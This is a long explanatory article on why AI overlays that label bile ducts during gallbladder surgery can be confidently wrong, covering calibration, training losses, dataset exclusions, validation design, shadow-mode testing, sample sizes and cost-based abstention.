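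| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cystic duct | 6 | 403.4 | 98.0% |
| Common bile duct | 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| Background | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

The software labels the tube as the cystic duct with 98% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on what the tube really is, so the confidence would still be 98% if it were the common bile duct.

Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 6, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as −4, −8 and −10, which are each ten lower. Low scores for every class might have been a useful sign that the patch resembles nothing in the training images, but softmax discards that information.

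The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so a model with no class for an aberrant right hepatic duct has to split that total among cystic duct, common bile duct and background. Background could mean "none of these", but it usually consists of fat and liver. An aberrant duct looks much more like another duct, so the model tends to label it as a familiar one.

Owen, Grammatikopoulou and colleagues reported a similar case in *Detection of critical structures in laparoscopic cholecystectomy using label relaxation and self-supervision*. Their model had one class for background and one for both the cystic duct and the cystic artery, with no separate class for other tubes. When three surgeons reviewed its output, one noticed that it had highlighted the common bile duct in one frame.

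Designers can give each class its own yes-or-no probability instead of making the classes share a total of 100%, so that all of the probabilities can be low. This helps with tissue that looks like nothing in the training set, but less with an unfamiliar duct, which may still look enough like a cystic duct to get a high probability.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the pixels it labels with about 80% confidence, about 80% should have the correct label. To check, researchers sort the pixels into bins by confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with the share of correct labels. Here is an invented example with 10,000 pixels:

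| Confidence | Pixels | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 9,000 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| 70–90% | 700 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 50–70% | 300 | 60% | 35% | 25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pixels in each bin. Here it is (9,000 × 1 + 700 × 10 + 300 × 25) / 10,000, or 2.35 percentage points, which papers usually write as 0.0235. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) points out that highly confident predictions dominate this average. The paper also uses the average calibration error, which counts every bin equally (12 points here), and the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin (25 points here).

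Kujur traces the concern to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, who showed that modern networks are systematically overconfident and that temperature scaling can greatly reduce the error. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, the temperature, before the softmax. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits labelled images kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the scores of 6, 2 and 0 become 3, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number can't change their order, so the label is still "cystic duct", and a surgeon whose display shows only colours sees no difference.

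A single temperature also can't lower the model's confidence about a duct in inflamed fat while leaving its confidence about the liver unchanged. Barfoot and colleagues note that such corrections have too few adjustable numbers to account for context. Lux, Berger and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond scalar losses* that these corrections tend to perform worse under domain shift, when the images differ from those the engineers used to choose the correction.

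### How a good average hides a bad duct

Suppose that 100 of the 9,000 pixels in the table's top row are labeled "cystic duct", and only 60 of those labels are right. The labels on the other 8,900 pixels, mostly liver and fat, are right 98.4% of the time, so the row's overall accuracy is still 98%. The model is badly overconfident about the cystic duct, which the surgeon is about to cut, but the ECE is still 0.0235. Averaging can hide overconfidence about rare patients in the same way.

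In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in calibration between tumour regions in brain scans from 126 patients. One of their two models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.091 for the whole tumour and 0.915 for the enhancing tumour, a smaller region that is important for treatment. Over most of the range of predicted probabilities, about 40% of the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) were enhancing tumour, whether the predicted probability was low or high.

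The error of 0.915 is hard to reconcile with the model's Dice score of 0.714 in that region (1 means perfect overlap). A model with that score must have labelled a good part of the region correctly, so I would not rely on the exact size of the error. The lack of any relation between the model's probabilities and the truth is stronger evidence that good calibration on a large region doesn't carry over to a small one inside it.

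*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes a monitor for surgical segmentation, cites earlier findings that uncertainty estimates can be well calibrated overall and still fail on individual cases.

### Training that rewards extreme probabilities

During training, software adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Choosing a loss is difficult when structures are small. If the cystic duct covers 500 of a frame's 100,000 pixels, a model that labels everything as background still gets 99.5% of the pixels right. Many designers therefore use Dice loss, which is 1 minus the Dice score. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of their areas, so a model that misses the duct entirely scores zero.

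Researchers have known since at least 2020 that Dice loss produces overconfident models, and Lux and colleagues explain why. If a network can't distinguish between the pixels in a group, it has to give them all the same probability of being duct, *p*. Suppose 60% of them are duct. Under cross-entropy, the other standard loss, each duct pixel pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, and each background pixel pushes it down in proportion to *p*. These balance when 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.4*p*, so *p* settles at 0.6, the true share.

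Under Dice loss, the pushes from duct and non-duct pixels both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*). The same one is therefore generally stronger at every value of *p* between 0 and 1, and both fade only as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The push from the duct pixels is stronger whenever their share of the group is more than half the model's current Dice score. At a Dice score of 0.70 the threshold is 35%, so training drives a group in which only 40% of the pixels are duct towards a probability of 100%.

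The same factor makes confident mistakes hard to correct. It is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but 0.0099 when *p* is 0.99. A background pixel that the model labels as duct with 99% confidence has about one twenty-fifth of the influence on training that it would have at 50%.

Lux and colleagues trained a model with Dice loss to outline masses on mammograms. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0058, which looks excellent, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in its worst bin was 0.32. Adding cross-entropy to Dice loss, a common compromise, left that gap at 0.31. They then changed the training so that each pixel's influence on the model's updates grew in proportion to its error, which reduced the gap to 0.15 and raised the Dice score from 65% to 74%.

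Barfoot and colleagues instead added a calibration error term to the training loss. This improved calibration on heart, abdominal, kidney and brain scans, although the version with the largest improvement often made the outlines less accurate. Diagnostic images are steadier and cleaner than surgical video, so these gains may be smaller in the operating room.

Training on few patients can make a model overconfident even with cross-entropy. The balance at 60% holds only while the network can't distinguish the pixels from one another. A large network trained on a small set can learn the peculiarities of each image and fit every training label separately. Once it labels every training pixel correctly, it can still reduce the loss by moving the scores further apart. Raising the confidence on a correct pixel from 98% to 99.9% cuts that pixel's loss from 0.020 to 0.001.

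Surgical datasets also take many frames from each operation, so thousands of frames may cover only a few dozen patients. Owen and colleagues had 3,050 labelled frames from 75 videos, sampled once a second for about 40 seconds each, and trained their model on 60% of the videos, or 45 operations. An anatomical variant found in one person in 50 would probably appear in one of those operations or in none.

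### Difficult cases left out of training

*Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) lists what each of 25 gallbladder studies excluded. Eight excluded nothing. Three that used the same type of detector left out severe inflammation and scarring, bleeding, or landmarks that were hard to see. Others left out abnormal anatomy, severe gallbladder inflammation, or operations in which the surgeon switched to open surgery.

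The largest public collection has a similar gap. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, a much wider range than earlier datasets. But it required a clear view for the 90 seconds before the surgeon applied the first clip, and excluded operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because conditions were unsafe. Nowak (2025), in *Review of clinical problems and ongoing technical challenges*, argues that the tools fail to carry over into practice because most research avoids complex operations.

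Some exclusions are hard to avoid because annotators can't outline a vessel they can't see. In *Real-time anatomy recognition in laparoscopic liver resection using video segmentation AI model*, surgeons labelled only clearly visible structures and left out areas that blood, smoke or instruments completely covered. This keeps guesses out of the training data, but it also gives the model no examples in which the right answer is "can't tell".

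Annotators may also have information that the model lacks. In *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein*, two surgeons labelled vessels that supply and drain the lower bowel. They confirmed the artery's identity at the point where the operating surgeon divided it, then traced it back through earlier frames. Where fat or an instrument hid part of a vessel, they filled in the edge using the visible walls, neighbouring frames and their knowledge of anatomy. These labels are probably more accurate than labels made from single frames. But they mark vessels as certain even in early frames where a surgeon who had not seen the later ones might reasonably have been unsure. A model trained on them learns to give a definite answer at that stage too.

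### Smoke, blood and unfamiliar cameras

Training fits the model's weights to one mix of images. Later images can differ from that mix because smoke lowers the contrast, blood covers the colours, inflammation thickens and blurs the tissue, or another hospital's camera shows the same liver in a different shade. These differences change the scores but don't necessarily make the model less confident. If smoke lowers all three scores by five, to 1, −3 and −5, the model still gives 98% for cystic duct.

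A model's confidence can rise as the image gets worse. Suppose that in a clear view, a tube scores 6 for cystic duct, 5 for common bile duct and 0 for background, which gives cystic duct a probability of 73%. The common bile duct score is high partly because the tube visibly runs down towards the duodenum. Smoke then hides that stretch, and the scores become 5, 1 and 0. The probability of cystic duct rises to 98% because the evidence for common bile duct is now hidden.

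Unusual anatomy is also a domain shift, but it can occur when the image is clear. Surgeons can see smoke and decide to distrust the overlay, but they may see no such warning sign when a duct is aberrant.

### A flat picture

A single-lens camera doesn't record distance directly. A tube's width on the screen is proportional to its real width divided by its distance from the lens, so a 4-millimetre duct at 40 millimetres and a 6-millimetre duct at 60 millimetres look equally wide. Movement, shadows and nearby instruments give some clues about depth, but a model that analyses one frame at a time can't use movement. A stereo camera would distinguish these two ducts by measuring the depth of visible surfaces, but it can't show where a duct runs under fat.

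More training can't recover information that the image doesn't contain. If the same picture could show either duct, a model can at best report how often such pictures show each one. Nowak proposes adding information from outside the video, such as a CT scan or MRCP (an MRI scan of the bile ducts) taken before the operation. A scan could reveal an unusual duct in advance, but the software would have to match the scan to a gallbladder that the surgeon has lifted and stretched, which introduces the alignment errors of navigation systems.

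### Errors that last for many frames

Smoothing labels over several frames works well for errors that vary at random from frame to frame, since they tend to cancel out, but it does little for an error with a lasting cause. Three seconds of video at 25 frames a second contain 75 frames, but if the camera is still, the frames are nearly identical and the model is likely to make the same mistake in all of them. That fits the trocar study by Athreya and colleagues, in which smoothing removed most of the flicker but few of the wrong labels.

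The review *Surgical Scene Understanding in the Era of Foundation AI Models* (2025) describes a network designed to make labels more consistent over time. The network also improved overlap with the reference outlines, but only by 1.30% on one dataset and 4.27% on another.

A stricter rule is to act only on the lowest of several recent scores. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) applies this rule to a system that judges the critical view of safety, scoring one frame per second and using the lowest score from the last three seconds. If the probabilities are 20%, 95% and 30%, the system uses 20%. If the model is wrong for all three seconds at 95%, 96% and 97%, the system uses 95%, so the rule doesn't catch the error.

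### When the experts disagree

All of these calculations treat the reference label as the truth, but experts often outline small ducts and vessels differently. Cosma and colleagues cite a model for the cystic duct and artery whose outlines overlapped the reference by 65%, while two annotators' outlines overlapped each other by about 70%. Both figures are intersection over union, which is the shared area divided by the total area that either outline covers. If two annotators each mark 1,000 pixels and overlap by 70%, they share about 824 of them.

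The model's average of 65% doesn't show how often it marks the wrong tube, so being close to the annotators' 70% doesn't mean it is nearly as good as a person. The annotators could have averaged 70% by always choosing the same tube and differing a little at its edges, or by agreeing perfectly in seven frames out of ten and marking entirely different tubes in the other three. The model's 65% could likewise come from small differences at the edges or from marking the wrong tube in some frames.

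Training on a single "correct" mask removes the disagreement. Owen and colleagues show a frame with two different outlines, both of which they call "arguably valid". Conventional training uses one of them and treats every pixel inside as 100% duct or artery and every pixel outside as 0%. When Owen and colleagues replaced these labels with values that fade towards the edge, the overlap on test videos rose from 0.50 to 0.62, and adding unlabelled frames raised it to 0.65. The faded labels allow for doubt about where a duct ends but still treat its identity as certain.

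Senior surgeons' labels are not necessarily more accurate than those of less experienced people. For *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, eight people outlined kidneys in 454 images. The share of outlines that overlapped the reference by more than 80% was about 70% for each of two senior surgeons, 75% and 82% for two junior urologists, and 68% and 70% for two people with no experience in urology. A kidney is large and easy to recognise, so these differences probably reflect how carefully people traced its edge and how the researchers made the reference. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well each person could identify a difficult duct.

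One response is to build models that can produce several plausible masks. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (Xu, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) lists the move towards such probabilistic segmentation among the field's main directions. Another response is to keep annotators' disagreement in the labels. In the SAGES challenge, three experts judged each criterion of the critical view and rated their confidence in each clip from 0 to 1. Their average confidence on the test clips was only 0.58.

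For the calibration part of the challenge, Alapatt and colleagues converted each expert's answer to 0.5 + (answer − 0.5) × confidence, where yes is 1 and no is 0, and averaged the three results to get the target. If two experts say yes with confidence 0.8 and 0.6, and the third says no with confidence 0.6, their answers become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The target is then 0.63, whereas a majority vote would have made it 1.

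The best entry came much closer to these targets than the existing baseline model, with a mean squared error of 0.022 instead of 0.124. This corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points instead of 35. But the most accurate entries were often not the best calibrated. The correlation between the accuracy and calibration rankings was only 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order, so a hospital can't infer good calibration from a high accuracy score.

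Even a three-person panel is a noisy reference. Suppose nine of the challenge's 20 experts would accept a view as complete, and the organisers pick three of the 20 at random. There is a 42% chance that at least two of the three accept it, in which case the video goes into the dataset as complete even though most of the experts would have rejected it.

Xiang and colleagues found that such borderline cases are common. In the SAGES training set, at least two of the three experts judged the view incomplete in 495 videos, but in 135 of those (27%) the third judged it complete. The researchers set a confirmation threshold in the standard way, aiming to confirm no more than 10% of incomplete views on average. The system wrongly confirmed eight of the 39 disputed test videos, or 21%.

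A more accurate model may make this worse. The better a model reproduces expert opinion, the higher it scores views that some experts would accept. If the overall rate of false confirmations stays at 10%, more of them fall on disputed videos and fewer on clearly incomplete ones. Xiang and colleagues prove this for an idealised panel drawn at random from a larger pool. Their models showed the same tendency, but the evidence from real videos is still weak because the correlation between accuracy and false confirmation of disputed videos was 0.89 with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.92.

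## Testing a system before surgeons see its labels

A model's confidence can't show how often it mislabels a duct, so developers have to measure that on operations where someone has established the anatomy independently. They can do most of this testing on recorded video, where a wrong label harms nobody. It makes sense to start with the tests that require the fewest resources, because a system that fails one doesn't need to go on to the next.

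### Fixing the intended use and the dangerous error

A model that is accurate enough for one use can be dangerous in another. EndoDigest, a program from Strasbourg, finds the moment when the surgeon cuts the cystic duct and saves a clip of the surrounding video for later review. Cosma and colleagues report that its timing was off by an average of 62.8 seconds in 100 test videos, and that 91% of its two-and-a-half-minute clips still let reviewers assess the critical view of safety. An error of a minute is tolerable when someone reviews the clip the next day, but a live warning that late could come after the surgeon has cut the duct.

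Before any testing, developers should write down who will use the output, at what point in the operation, and what they expect that person to do. They should also define the dangerous error precisely enough to judge whether it occurred in each operation. For a gallbladder overlay, the error might be that the system labels any part of the common bile duct, the common hepatic duct or an aberrant duct as "cystic duct" for at least one second during the 30 seconds before the surgeon applies a clip.

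Unless developers define success before testing, they can look at the results and pick the most flattering score. Pixel accuracy is often flattering, since a model can miss a duct that covers 1% of the frame and still score 99%.

### Keeping each patient's images together

Frames from the same operation look alike, so developers have to put all of a patient's frames in either the training set or the test set. If they split the frames at random instead, the test set will include near-copies of training images.

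Ghobadi, Ismail and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time robust liver and gallbladder segmentation during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, used a public collection of 8,080 images from only 17 videos. They picked 4,040 images at random and randomly split them into 2,828 for training, 808 for validation and 404 for testing. Each image therefore had a 35% chance of being used for training. If a test image had ten near-identical neighbours, there was about a 99% chance (1 − 0.65¹⁰) that at least one of them was in the training set. The best model's outlines of the liver and gallbladder had an overlap score of 0.959 out of 1 with the reference outlines.

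The researchers then tried the model on images from a hospital in Selangor, Malaysia. It left large areas of the liver and gallbladder unmarked, and in places it confused blood with liver. Nobody had labelled these images, so the researchers could judge the result only by eye. The liver and gallbladder are among the largest structures and the easiest to recognise, so a model that labels ducts might well have done worse.

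The study can't show how much of the drop came from the random split and how much from the unfamiliar images. Splitting the 17 videos by patient would have helped, because a lower score on new patients from the same collection would have pointed to the split. But a tenth of the patients would be only about two, and the 8,080 images have little anatomical variety because they come from just 17 people. Ghobadi and colleagues also compare their score of 0.959 with 0.79 for an earlier model by Madani and colleagues, who used images from 136 institutions. A hospital choosing by score alone would have picked the model developed with far less varied images.

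### Unselected operations from other hospitals

A test on new patients from the same hospital uses the same cameras, surgeons and working habits, so it can't show whether the model depends on them. When the EndoDigest team tested their program on 144 operations from four centres, its average error roughly doubled, to 124 seconds, and the share of usable clips fell from 91% to 75%. For a fair test, developers have to keep the model and its thresholds fixed. If they adjust a threshold after seeing the new hospital's results, they need to test the model again at another hospital.

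The operations should also be consecutive, because selection can remove the cases in which the model would fail. Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*, collected 230 videos and built their model from 95 that showed mild inflammation, leaving out cases with severe inflammation or abnormal bile ducts. A test with the same exclusions would not show how the model labels anatomy in such patients.

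Even the large SAGES collection is selective, since the organisers rejected 387 of the 1,419 donated videos (27%). Surgeons may also have preferred to donate videos of operations that went well.

A consecutive series will include some operations in which even experts can't identify the duct. Developers can't score the system's labels in those operations as right or wrong, but they should still record them, because the hospital needs to know if the system confidently labels a tube "cystic duct" when a panel of surgeons can't tell what it is. Cosma and colleagues add that developers should report every failure of the video feed or the software, since leaving out operations with such failures makes the system look more dependable than it is.

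### Which figure counts false safe labels

The external test of GoNoGoNet shows how to choose the right figure. Laplante, Namazi and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform*, compared its zones with those of six expert surgeons on 47 frames from 25 operations, which nine surgeons had performed in three countries. Corallino and colleagues note that the test left out operations with a poor view of the hepatocystic triangle. They also give the results from the model's development, so the two sets of Go-zone figures can be compared:

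| Figure | What it measures | Development | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all pixels classified correctly | 94% | 92% |
| Sensitivity | Share of the experts' Go zone that the model marked as Go | 69% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of the model's Go zone that the experts also marked as Go | 74% | 70% |

Background pixels account for much of the 92% accuracy. The model correctly marked 52% of the pixels inside the experts' Go zone (its sensitivity) and correctly left 97% of those outside it unmarked as Go (its specificity). If the Go zone covers a share *g* of the frame, then 0.52*g* + 0.97(1 − *g*) = 0.92, which makes *g* about 11%. A model that marked no pixels as Go would therefore have been about 89% accurate.

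A sensitivity of 52% means that the model failed to mark 48% of the tissue that experts considered safe. These omissions make the display less useful, but they don't put anyone at risk by themselves. Sensitivity also doesn't show how often the model labels unsafe tissue as safe. A model that marked the whole frame as safe, including the common bile duct, would have a sensitivity of 100%.

To measure false safe labels, researchers need the share of the experts' No-Go zone that the model marks as Go. The summary figures don't include this share, but they put rough limits on it. In a frame of 100,000 pixels, about 89,000 lie outside the experts' Go zone, and the model wrongly marks 3% of them, or about 2,700, as Go. The corresponding figures for the No-Go zone imply that it covers about 20,000 pixels. The share of dangerous tissue marked as safe would be about 13% if all the wrongly marked pixels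 lay in the No-Go zone, and zero if they all lay in the neutral tissue outside both zones. These limits are approximate because the published figures are averages over frames that varied widely.

Even when researchers report the right percentage, they should also report in how many operations the system marked any part of a duct green. If a system marks 1% of the No-Go zone as safe, the error could be a thin strip along the zone's edge in every patient, or a large green patch over the common bile duct in a few.

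A more sensitive model can also wrongly mark more tissue as safe. Corallino and colleagues list two later Go-zone models by Protserov and colleagues. The first marked 82% of the experts' Go zone, but only 48% of the tissue it marked was inside that zone, and its zones were 92% too large. The second marked 75% of the experts' Go zone, 53% of the tissue it marked was inside that zone, and its zones were 48% too large. A developer who ranked the two by sensitivity would choose the first, which wrongly marked more tissue as safe.

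### Results by structure and difficulty

Developers should report these figures separately for each structure, because large, distinctive objects raise the average. *Enhancing surgical object detection in laparoscopic cholecystectomy with explicit positional relationship modeling* found the gallbladder and the instruments easier to detect than the cystic duct, cystic artery and cystic plate. According to Cosma and colleagues, none of the models compared in the paper reached 25% on these three structures under a strict version of average precision that rewards close overlap.

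Testers also need to separate results by difficulty. Surgeons can grade a gallbladder's appearance on a standard scale such as Parkland, and record whether the patient had scarring, bleeding or unusual ducts. This can reveal that a model with a good average does well in easy operations and badly in inflamed ones. So far, researchers have done little of this work. Cosma and colleagues describe a model for marking scar tissue, built from 21 operations for acute inflammation, and a method for coping with blood, tested on 99 images from 20 patients.

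Developers can also take a clear recording and add blur, smoke or a smear on the lens. The anatomy stays the same, so if the label changes from "common bile duct" to "cystic duct", the image quality must be the cause. Developers still need to test the system on recordings of difficult operations, because inflammation changes the tissue itself.

### Enough cases where the right answer is no

Yin, Lien and Chiu (2025), in *Deep learning implementation for extrahepatic bile duct detection*, developed a detector for operations in which surgeons use indocyanine green, a dye that makes the bile ducts glow under near-infrared light. On short video clips, it had an accuracy of 94.4% and found the common bile duct in 99.4% of the clips that contained it. Cosma and colleagues worked back from the published percentages to the counts:

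| | Duct in the clip | No duct in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a duct | 465 | 25 |
| Detector reports no duct | 3 | 6 |

The duct was present in 468 of the 499 clips (93.8%), so a program that always reported a duct would have been right on only three fewer clips than the detector. The detector reported "no duct" nine times and was wrong three times, so a surgeon who took that answer to mean the area was clear would have been misled a third of the time. With only nine such answers, the true error rate for them could be anywhere from about 7 to 70%.

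The figures change considerably if fewer clips contain the duct. The table is based on the assumption that the detector still misses three of every 468 ducts and still correctly identifies six of every 31 clips that don't contain a duct.

| Clips that contain the duct | Accuracy | "No duct" answers that are wrong | "Duct" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% (the actual test) | 94% | 33% | 5% |
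| 50% | 59% | 3% | 45% |
| 20% | 35% | 1% | 76% |

A "no duct" result becomes much more reliable as ducts become rarer, but the detector falsely reports a duct in about four-fifths of the clips without one, so surgeons might soon learn to ignore it. These calculations depend on only 31 clips without the duct. The detector's true rate of recognising such clips could be anywhere from about 7% to 37%. That uncertainty alone means the 3% in the middle row could be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

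Some tests contain no negative cases. In one described by Cosma and colleagues, a detector reported a complete critical view in all 40 planned operations, and three surgeons, judging the view independently, agreed every time. The result is encouraging about complete views, but it can't show whether the detector would have recognised an incomplete one.

### The SAGES challenge

When each laboratory uses its own reference labels, nobody can tell whether one model's higher score reflects a better model or an easier test. SAGES set up its Critical View of Safety Challenge partly to solve this problem. Thirteen teams trained models on 700 videos and submitted the models for testing on 300 videos that the organisers had withheld. At each moment, the models could use only the current and earlier frames, as they would during surgery.

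The organisers measured accuracy by how well each model ranked frames that met a criterion of the critical view above frames that didn't. The best entry scored 69.1 out of 100, compared with 59.1 for an existing model that the organisers had retrained on the same videos. Only six of the 13 entries beat that baseline on accuracy, but 12 beat it on calibration.

The most accurate entries were often not the best calibrated, and differences in method may partly explain this. Four of the five most accurate entries combined several models, but only one of the five best-calibrated entries did. This is weak evidence because there were so few teams.

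To test robustness, the organisers measured accuracy on ten subsets of the videos that differed in features such as camera, country and the use of a robot. They set aside the worst subset and used the lowest remaining score. The best entry scored 59.1 and the baseline 50.6. Dropping one subset stops a small, unusual group from deciding the ranking, but it may also hide the patients for whom the model works worst, so a hospital should ask for all ten results.

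The challenge is also a weaker test of how systems perform at unfamiliar hospitals than its worldwide collection of videos suggests. The same eight camera manufacturers supplied equipment for the training and test videos. The videos came from 24 countries, with 23 represented in the training set and 18 in the test set, so at least 17 of the test countries had also contributed training videos.

Alapatt and colleagues' comparison doesn't support their claim that the best systems are approaching expert-level performance. The five most accurate entries averaged 60.3 on a score that combines misses and false alarms, compared with 36.9 for an "expert" lower bound. The organisers gave that lower bound the minority answer whenever the three-person panel split two to one, so it was wrong on every disputed judgement and doesn't represent a real surgeon's performance. A panel member picked at random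 would have agreed with the majority two times out of three on those judgements. The entries also did worst on the criterion that two and only two structures enter the gallbladder, the one most directly concerned with finding an extra duct.

### Shadow mode

A test on recorded video can't show whether a system works during an operation. The software may fall behind the live video, crash, or produce nonsense when the assistant takes the camera out to clean it. Shadow mode, in which the system runs during surgery but the surgeon doesn't see its output, can reveal these problems.

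*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes three operations in Strasbourg in November 2021 in which SurgFlow was run this way. Several models worked at once to identify the stage of the operation, the instruments and the anatomy, and to assess the critical view. They processed about 60 frames a second, fast enough to keep up with the video.

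The main outcome was the number of malfunctions, and there were none. But with only three operations, the true malfunction rate could be as high as 63%. Mascagni and colleagues describe the predictions as high quality, but they judged them only by eye and give no error rate. All three patients went home the same day without complications. These outcomes don't show whether the labels were safe, because the surgeons never saw them.

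A larger shadow study could measure dangerous errors as follows:

1. The developers fix the software version and its thresholds.
2. The hospital runs the system in every eligible operation over a set period and logs each label, delay and interruption.
3. Before the first clip, the surgeon names the structures aloud for the recording.
4. Reviewers who haven't seen the system's labels identify the structures from the whole video and from any later scans or complications.
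5. The researchers count the operations with a dangerous error and check what the surgeon had called the same structure.

The last step tests whether the system and the surgeon make their mistakes in different operations or in the same ones.

Reviewers need the rest of the video because a duct that looks ambiguous before clipping may become identifiable later. The hospital should also decide in advance what an engineer in the room should do if they notice a possible injury on the hidden display. Speaking up could protect the patient, but the system would then have influenced the operation, so the researchers would have to record it.

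Surgeons don't see the labels in shadow mode, so it can't show how they would respond to a wrong one. A system with few errors could still cause more harm than one with more errors if its errors were harder to spot and surgeons followed most of them.

### How many operations a test needs

If a system makes a dangerous error in a share *p* of operations, the chance of seeing none in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test finds no such errors, setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a conventional upper limit for the true rate of roughly 3/*n*.

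| Operations with no dangerous error | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

After 300 operations without a dangerous error, the true error rate could still be about one in 100. Ruling out a rate above 0.15%, the lower end of the range for major bile duct injury, takes about 2,000 operations without such an error, or about 3,200 with one.

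A system doesn't necessarily need an error rate below the injury rate, because surgeons will notice some wrong labels. If they followed one false safe label in ten, an error rate of 1.5% would lead to a wrong action in 0.15% of operations. But developers can't assume a figure like one in ten without testing how surgeons use the display.

These numbers refer to operations, and thousands of frames from one patient don't replace more patients. Even 300 operations include few cases of rare anatomy. If one patient in 50 has a particular duct variant, about six of the 300 will have it, and even if the system makes no errors in those six, its true error rate for the variant could still be as high as 39%. Developers therefore have to seek out extra recordings of patients with rare anatomy. They should report those results separately, since adding them to the consecutive series would make the variant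 look more common than it is.

Showing that a system prevents injuries would take a much larger study. If the system halved the rate of major injury from 0.3% to 0.15%, a trial would need about 15,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cosma and colleagues suggest introducing the system at different hospitals at randomly chosen times and using registries to track injuries. This is more practical than a conventional trial, but it may need more patients because those in the same hospital share surgeons and equipment.

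### How far the testing has gone

Cosma and colleagues graded the 39 reports in their review by the most advanced kind of evidence each provided:

| Stage | Evidence | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recorded images, without a clearly separate set of test operations | 5 |
| 1 | Internal testing with patients or operations kept separate | 19 |
| 2 | Testing on a later period, another hospital or several centres | 8 |
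| 3 | Live testing in the operating room, including shadow mode | 6 |
| 4A | Monitoring after deployment | 1 |
| 4B | A comparison showing safety or benefit for patients | 0 |

A system at a higher stage isn't necessarily more accurate. SurgFlow's three operations count as stage 3, while a test on hundreds of recordings from other hospitals would be stage 2. Many of the 39 reports also come from a few research programmes that repeatedly developed or tested related models, so they shouldn't be counted as 39 independent tests.

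The only report at stage 4A is *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026). It had no comparison group, so the surgeons' critical views may have improved because they knew software was scoring their work or because of other training.

None of the 39 measured whether bile duct injuries fell, so they don't show whether the systems can prevent them. Cosma and colleagues, whose search ended in August 2026, also found no trial that randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to operations with or without AI and compared clinical outcomes chosen in advance.

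## Deciding when the system should stay silent

A system that did well in testing will still meet tubes it can't identify, so its designers have to decide when it should withhold a label. That decision depends on how likely the label is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong one would do. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces this kind of abstention to a 1970 paper by Chow on classification.

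### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a piece of tissue is critical. If the system shows the tissue as harmless, there is a chance *p* of a miss. If it warns about the tissue or withholds the harmless label, there is a chance 1 − *p* of a false alarm. Count a false alarm as a cost of 1 and a miss as a cost of *R*. Showing the tissue as harmless then has an expected cost of *pR*, and not doing so has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The harmless label is the better choice only when

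*pR* < 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* < 1/(1 + *R*).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is a 1% probability that the tube is the common bile duct. The tube in the earlier softmax example had a 98.0% probability of being the cystic duct and a 1.8% probability of being the common bile duct, so the system should withhold the label "cystic duct" even though it is by far the most likely answer. Software that paints whichever of two classes is more likely treats the two errors as equally bad.

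Surgeons have to choose *R*, and it may change during an operation. Just before the first clip, a false alarm might add a few minutes of dissection, while a miss could lead to the loss of the patient's main bile duct. If surgeons set *R* at 999 for that moment, the limit falls to 0.1%.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Suppose the model gives a 0.5% chance that a tube is critical when the true figure is 5%. Since 0.5% is below the 1% limit, the rule permits the harmless label. Over 1,000 such tubes, showing the label would cause 50 misses, for a total penalty of 4,950. Withholding it would cause 950 false alarms, for a penalty of 950. Following the rule is therefore about five times worse than withholding the label, and the surgeon could not tell this from the screen.

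Developers need a lot of data to check the model's low probabilities. By the 3/*n* limit used for testing, they would need about 300 tubes that the model rated as unlikely to be critical, each from a different patient and none of them critical, to support a claim that fewer than 1% of such tubes are critical.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest way to abstain is to withhold any label whose confidence falls below a set level. Instead of confidence, designers often use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has 100% of the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

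*Uncertainty-Aware Organ Classification for Surgical Data Science Applications in Laparoscopy* (Moccia, Wirkert and colleagues, 2017) tested such a threshold on keyhole-surgery images from seven pigs. The classifier sorted small image patches into six tissues, such as liver and spleen. On colour images, keeping only the high-confidence patches raised the median accuracy from 81% to 93%.

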